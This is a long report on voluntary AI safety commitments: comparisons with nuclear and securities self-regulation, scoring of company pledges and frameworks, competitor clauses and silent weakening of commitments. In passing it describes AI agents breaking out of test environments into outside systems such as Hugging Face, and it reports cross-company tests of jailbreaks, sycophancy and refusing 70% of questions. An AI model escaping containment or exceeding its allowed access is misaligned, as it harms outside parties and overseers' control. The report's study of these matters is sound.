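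The commission did not think the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, could do the job. The API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, but it was also the industry's principal lobbyist and regularly fought rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer. ThinkProgress' *Spill commission the American Petroleum Institute is compromised* quotes the commission as saying that this compromised the API's ability to set reliable standards. Van Ryan's *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011) reported that Erik Milito, an API director, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident".

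Two months later the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety under its own standards and certification arm. The API stressed that this arm had separate funding and that outside bodies audited and accredited it (McIntyre, 2011, *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*). These were real protections, but the Center still belonged to the lobby group that the commission had judged unsuitable.

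In May 2016 the National Academies repeated the call for an independent organisation with no advocacy role, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). Its report suggested separating the Center from the API and requiring every organisation working offshore to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Neither change had been made five years after the Center's launch.

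Oil companies had fair reasons not to copy INPO. Their industry is more fragmented than nuclear power, their equipment moves around, and there can be more than one right way to drill a well. They also worried that inspectors would expose their trade secrets. These problems make inspection harder, but they don't explain why the main lobby group had to own the safety body.

There doesn't seem to be a study of the Center comparable to those of Responsible Care, so it's hard to say whether it has made drilling safer. The episode is more useful as evidence about how safety bodies are designed, because the industry accepted the idea of one quite quickly but kept much more control over it than the commission had wanted.

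### Securities trading: a club that brokers cannot refuse

FINRA's members fund it, but it works very differently from a trade association. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong. Until 1983, a broker could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and answer directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a broker that breaks its rules. An expelled broker generally can't deal with the public, so expulsion can end the business.

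The SEC in turn oversees FINRA: it approves most rule changes, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. This gives some protection to small brokers if larger competitors try to use the rules against them, and to the public if the members all prefer weak rules.

FINRA therefore avoids two problems from the worked example of five AI developers. Brokers can't benefit from others' compliance while staying outside the scheme, and those who cheat face a real penalty. But inspectors can still miss serious violations. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his enormous fraud, and so did the SEC. As with INPO, the scheme's benefits are hard to measure because there are hardly any comparable brokers outside it.

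OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body modeled on FINRA, but without mandatory membership or oversight by a federal agency, it would be more like Responsible Care.

### How AI differs

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. INPO dealt with 26 utilities in 2011, while there are only a few leading AI laboratories, and each would know that its refusal could make the agreement fail. But unlike most of the utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers, so sharing a safety technique may mean giving a rival something valuable. And if all the developers join at once, researchers will have no comparison group, as happened with INPO, and will need good records of incidents from before the standard began.

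AI also changes much faster than reactors, so an inspector who came every 24 months would miss several generations of models. Even after more than four decades, INPO is having trouble fitting its rules to new, small reactors. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework that INPO had developed for much larger plants. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed, hopes to join. A new AI body should therefore expect to rewrite its rules often.

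Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for AI than they were for nuclear power. An American household can't easily switch to electricity from a Chinese reactor, but Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model during an emergency. FINRA can bar a broker from serving American customers because the law controls who may serve them, but it is much harder to exclude a model that anyone can download.

The lack of an established AI regulator may matter most. At Peach Bottom, the engineers could take their evidence to an agency that had licensed the plant and could close it. State laws can punish some failures by AI developers, but no American agency licenses frontier models in this way. A developer could therefore carry on training even if a standards body gave it its worst rating.

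## What had AI developers promised before July 2026, and did they keep it?

By July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each signed two sets of voluntary commitments, one at the White House in 2023 and one in Seoul in 2024. They had mostly kept their promises to test models and publish documents about them. There is much less public evidence that they kept their promises on security or on rewarding outsiders who find faults. The promises also dealt mainly with models that companies were about to release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

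### Eight commitments at the White House

The Biden administration persuaded seven companies to sign the first set of commitments, which it announced on 21 July 2023. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight.

The companies promised to red-team new models for every major public release, using their own staff and independent experts. They would test whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit weaknesses in software, or help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They would also test what it could do with tools and physical systems, and whether it was biased.

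The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model. The report would cover the model's abilities and limits, its effects on society, the safety tests the company had run, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out dangerous details.

The wording on reporting was softer. The companies said they would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and that they would set up or join a forum for doing so. No company promised to notify an authority when an incident happened.

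In the other five commitments, the companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would offer rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who found faults. They would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

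The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything already released. A company whose new model was slightly less powerful than a rival's therefore did not have to report on it. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that, for these companies, the White House compared each new model with the company's own best one. This change was sensible because few of the newcomers were likely to build the best model in the world. But a company could still release a cheaper, somewhat weaker model without reporting on it.

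The commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out the day they were announced. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered mostly the same issues. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' promises.

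### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their promise to set up or join a forum by launching the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement.

The founders gave the Forum four aims: to support safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and encourage useful applications of AI. They limited membership to companies that build frontier models. According to Wang and colleagues, the Forum is a non-profit association that publishes technical reports partly to help its members carry out their voluntary commitments. It later added an agreement on information sharing.

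The Forum's founding aims did not include inspecting or punishing members, so it could help companies that were willing to cooperate but had little power over the rest. The chemical industry's association was in much the same position during the first decade of Responsible Care.

### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

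At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, developers each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes the usual risk thresholds, tests and added protections. A company continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. If no protections would be enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

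This promise was much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. Companies were encouraged to consult their governments and outside evaluators "as appropriate", but neither gained a right to check. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
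|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts for major public releases | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Disclosure | A public report on each significant new model | A published safety framework, and public information on how the company applies it |
| Reporting | Work toward sharing information with companies and governments | Share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, "as appropriate" |
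| Duty to stop | None | No development or deployment if protections cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Models covered | More powerful overall than any released model | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so |
| Deadline | Immediate | February 2025 for the framework |
| Penalty | None | None |

In 2025, several developers added safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold, which the Seoul text allowed. So in practice the promise to stop amounted to a promise to add safeguards, and outsiders had little way of telling whether those safeguards were good enough.

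The Seoul commitments came closer than the White House ones to covering what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, because they applied to training as well as release. It is still hard to say whether OpenAI broke them, because they let a company decide whether an assessment during training was "appropriate" and set no threshold for how well it had to seal a test environment. OpenAI probably came closest to breaching the requirement to assign clear responsibilities and enough resources to managing these risks, since the people who restarted its testing did not know what their colleagues had already seen.

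### OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond anything they had promised. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3, which reasons at length before it answers, generally behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help a simulated user with harmful projects. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear.

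In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused much less often but made more mistakes.

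Both companies published some results that favored their rival, which makes the exercise more believable than either company's tests of its own models. The scores are less useful for ranking the companies, because each team had developed its tests while working on its own models and so knew those models' weaknesses better than its rival's. People can also disagree about whether a model that refuses 70% of difficult questions is careful or just unhelpful.

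The exchange was a pilot, and it did not affect any release because customers already had the models. It also depended on goodwill between two competitors. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety testing. A similar exchange in 2026 might have revealed a released model's tendency to break out of its test environment, but it would have included OpenAI's unreleased research model only if OpenAI had agreed to share it.

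### How the companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check on the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "external red-teaming" and "insider threat detection program", and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

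| Company | Score | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

These scores come from the version in the October 2025 conference proceedings. The reported overall mean varies slightly, but not by enough to matter. The proceedings version gives 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results, and other copies give 52% or 53%. The company scores in the table average 52.5%.

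The six Forum members took the top six places, with an average of 74%, compared with about 40% for everybody else. Forum membership can directly explain very little of this gap. It helped a company earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but one point is worth only about 3 percentage points. The members are also large companies that build their own leading models and had published more about safety before they signed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged under 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. In the chemical industry, members of the voluntary scheme polluted more than non-members, a pattern the AI companies don't show. But we can't tell from either comparison what a company would have done if it had never signed.

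A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the scores count only what companies disclosed. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company that protected its model weights very well but published nothing about it would get no credit. Some commitments also fit certain signatories poorly. Palantir and Scale AI mostly do not build frontier models, so it is odd to mark them down for not describing how they protect one.

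A high score can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, about nineteen months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could keep a model contained while testing it, so the score could be accurate without being a general measure of safety.

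### Which promises companies kept most often

The differences between promises are more informative than the differences between companies:

| What the company promised | Signatories with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describe what its model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Say what people should not use the model for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
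| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises at the top required very little of companies. A company that wants to sell a model will describe what the model can do anyway, and a list of forbidden uses helps protect the company if a customer does something terrible. Every signatory got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models at the time. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies shared information about risks through the consortium.

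Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But eight of the 16 got full marks because they didn't build models that produce either. The other eight still averaged 84%, perhaps because many of them already followed an industry standard for labelling content. An existing standard gives a company something definite to adopt, unlike a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

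Security of model weights had the lowest average score. The study's summary gives 17%, which matches its company-level results, although the main text gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. These scores are the hardest to interpret because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

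Companies averaged only 34% on bug bounties, and eight scored zero. Secrecy can't explain these scores, because a company has no reason to hide a reward that it wants outsiders to claim. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, found gaps in existing programmes. OpenAI's excluded faults in its models, and those at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the commitment was so vague that a bounty with these gaps arguably complied.

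Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the White House text names. Meta replied that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This is scientifically reasonable, since a model that cannot break into a computer will probably find it hard to spread to one. But Meta had promised to give significant attention to self-replication, and it substituted a test it chose itself.

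Checking whether a company tested a model properly is even harder. In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week, according to a Washington Post investigation that Transformer cites. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. A rushed test and a careful one get the same score on a scale that awards a point for red-teaming but none for allowing enough time to do it.

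### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was much easier to check because it called for a document by a set date.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. Naver and the American start-up Magic followed later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. These six companies probably would not all have finished in the same month without a deadline.

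Three days before that summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added new signatories. They were Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). Nvidia's framework came out later in 2025. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page showed the following position:

| | Original 16 signatories | Added in February 2025 |
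|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Had not published one | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Twelve of the 20 had kept this promise. Ten of the original 16 had at least a draft soon after the deadline, and none of the other six had caught up by the end of the year. They faced no penalty. The four newest signatories had only a few days' notice if they took the deadline literally.

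xAI's first version was a draft. The company said it would finish it within three months, missed its own deadline in May 2025, and published a final version in August.

The missing companies matter because one of them, Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, including the one Hugging Face turned to in July 2026. People can run these models without the company's safeguards, so a developer like Zhipu needs to decide before releasing a model what it would do about a dangerous ability.

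In December 2024, 17 members of China's AI Industry Alliance signed commitments to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to pay more attention to misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the results, so its American rivals had no way of knowing what it had found. It may well have kept its promise, though, since the commitments, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, concentrated on doing the tests.

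In January 2026, California's SB 53 turned part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty for large developers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is not yet clear what counts as one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

A company could publish a framework on time and still leave out the most important part of the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine include capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

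Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework covering both parts of the promise not to develop or deploy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and Nvidia for halting development only, and Cohere for neither. Six is a generous count because METR recorded whether a provision existed, not how strict it was.

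Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, examined the same twelve companies in more detail. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and deals with risks, and who makes the decisions.

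Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

The gap between the median score and the combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion. Both arrangements are ordinary in a bank or an airline, and a company can introduce them without solving any scientific problem.

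The frameworks also had more technical weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero for looking for dangers that nobody had anticipated. The frameworks mostly addressed the danger of people losing control of a model by describing research that companies hoped to do, rather than precautions they would take. This was a fairly accurate warning about 2026, when agents at two of the best-prepared companies broke into other people's systems and neither company noticed until afterwards.

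The 34% score measures what Anthropic wrote down, not the share of its promises that it kept, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. The benchmark is also demanding, and one of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos, led the work that produced it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic could therefore get 80% from Wang and colleagues and 34% here. It could show that it was doing most of what the White House text described, but that text set a much lower standard than an aviation regulator would.

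The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and an optional company questionnaire, and independent experts grade each company from A to F. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe used 33 indicators in six domains, one of which was safety frameworks. In July 2025 the experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got a D, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek got an F. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme risks. The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition was still a C+.

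The experts can consider things that a checklist misses, such as whether a published test was any good. But their grades depend more on their own judgement, and a company that ignores the questionnaire may get a lower grade than its practice deserves. Three quite different methods still put Anthropic first or second, which is reassuring, though none of them could have detected a problem that a company had not found in itself.

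### Late and missing safety reports

Most large developers began routinely publishing a system card, or "model card", with each major model. In 2025, three of them released important models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had had thorough safety checks, including some by outside testers.

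OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not intend to write one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later, after researchers at rival companies had complained in public.

All these cases came after the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, so they did not affect the companies' scores. The cases suggest that even disclosure, which developers were fairly good at, became less reliable when a company was rushing a release.

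OpenAI had the best defence. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and OpenAI had a stronger case than Google that its new model, GPT-4.1, was exempt. But the cross-company tests that summer showed that the exemption was a poor one, because a less capable model isn't necessarily safer, particularly if the company has spent less time on it. GPT-4.1 was among the models that Anthropic found most willing to help with harmful requests, while o3, which was more capable and did have a system card, behaved much better.

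Google's reply was weaker because people outside the company were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were exposed to the same risks whatever Google called the release. If companies had to publish a report as soon as the first outsider got access, calling a model "experimental" or "not a frontier model" would not excuse them. Even that rule would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because nobody outside the company had access to it before it broke into outsiders' servers.

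## What happens to a company's promise when a rival moves ahead?

A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model has to decide what it will do if a rival releases one that is just as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a clause for this in their safety frameworks. OpenAI can lower its safeguards once it has confirmed that a rival is not using them. Anthropic promises to delay an extremely capable model, but only while it has a clear lead.

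### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause about "marginal risk", the risk that one more model adds when similar models already exist. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI prevents less harm by making its own model refuse, because people can use the rival's model instead.

OpenAI can use the clause if another frontier developer has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

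- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a rival had developed one but not released it.

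Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may summarise or redact it.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause. After the Hugging Face attack it added safeguards, including monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

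In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite the whole framework with help from outside organisations. It had expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level, but by then it thought its Astra model might already have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework by the end of that month, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force.

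### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. It separately lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

An appendix on competitors applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

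The "highly capable" threshold requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress in AI has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A model could be very good at breaking into computers and still not trigger the duty.

The two companies also handle uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. If OpenAI can't tell what a rival has done, its original safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, it lacks clear evidence of a lead, so it has no duty to delay. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often have too little information to know whether the scenario applies.

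Anthropic has to publish more than OpenAI does. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, the report has to cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of going ahead
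- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic can redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so.

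### Google DeepMind's clause

Google DeepMind has been less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Outsiders could not tell from this what a rival would have to do before Google relaxed a safeguard, or what Google would then publish. The company has revised the framework twice since.

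Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve developers they studied measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let the whole group weaken its standards over time.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's old commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

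Anthropic says in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

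Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the protections in the old policy. Anthropic cites the American research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

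The policy itself includes the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

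These reasons support different changes. An unachievable security standard is a good reason to revise the standard but a poor reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet the standard. The argument about competitors does apply to the pause, but it was a prediction. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". In May 2025 it had met the only demanding level it had reached, at what it calls reasonable cost.

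### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that abandoning them made coordination harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance. He also reports that many observers had come to expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

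*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the change, defends it, noting that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

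Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* looked back at an earlier description of if-then commitments, in which developers would delay a model "if needed" to get protections in place. One reader thought it would be odd if this meant delaying only if every other developer did too.

The defence shows that Anthropic had kept the right to change its policy, which is different from making a conditional promise. If a company says "we will pause if our rivals do", others can plan for the possibility that it won't, whereas if it says "we will pause" and keeps the right to amend the policy, they will rely on the pause until the policy changes. Mowshowitz's complaint about trust therefore still applies even if Anthropic never broke the letter of its policy.

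Anthropic's later actions count in its favour. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even when the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026). In November it announced the six-week delay to its next flagship model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. So it was too pessimistic to expect that Anthropic would do nothing costly. But a rival could not have counted on the delay beforehand, which limits its value as a basis for cooperation.

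Anthropic also replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A company can evidently still make progress under a softer goal, at least when the goal is a research project that doesn't put it behind its rivals.

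### How companies report changes to their promises

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and defended the decision at length. Companies make many other changes to their frameworks without such an explanation, and a company that can reword its framework unnoticed has little need for a competitor clause.

Zhu's *Silent Revision* compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. For each of 710 commitments, it records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, or added it in the new version.

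A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. For example, replacing "must" with "may" is material.

Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, it is partly announced. If the account does not identify the change at all, it is silent. The study gives two rates:

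strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no accounts of its four revisions, so these rates cover the other eight. Of 392 material changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced, which gives the overall rates of 64% and 30%.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
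|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
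| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they left 70% of weakenings unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more likely to go unmentioned in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

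Anthropic did not publish its usual marked-up text with version 3.0, its largest revision. The argument about the pause was hard to miss, but Anthropic's account did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The finding that 75% of changes weakened or removed a commitment covers only changes to existing commitments, and leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If these are included, weakenings and removals make up a little under half of all material changes. An added commitment may be trivial, but it may also be better than the one it replaced. The 75% is therefore good evidence about what happens to existing promises, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall.

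The 64% figure depends partly on what counts as one change. Companies often describe changes by theme, so one theme that covers several commitments can count as several silent changes. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

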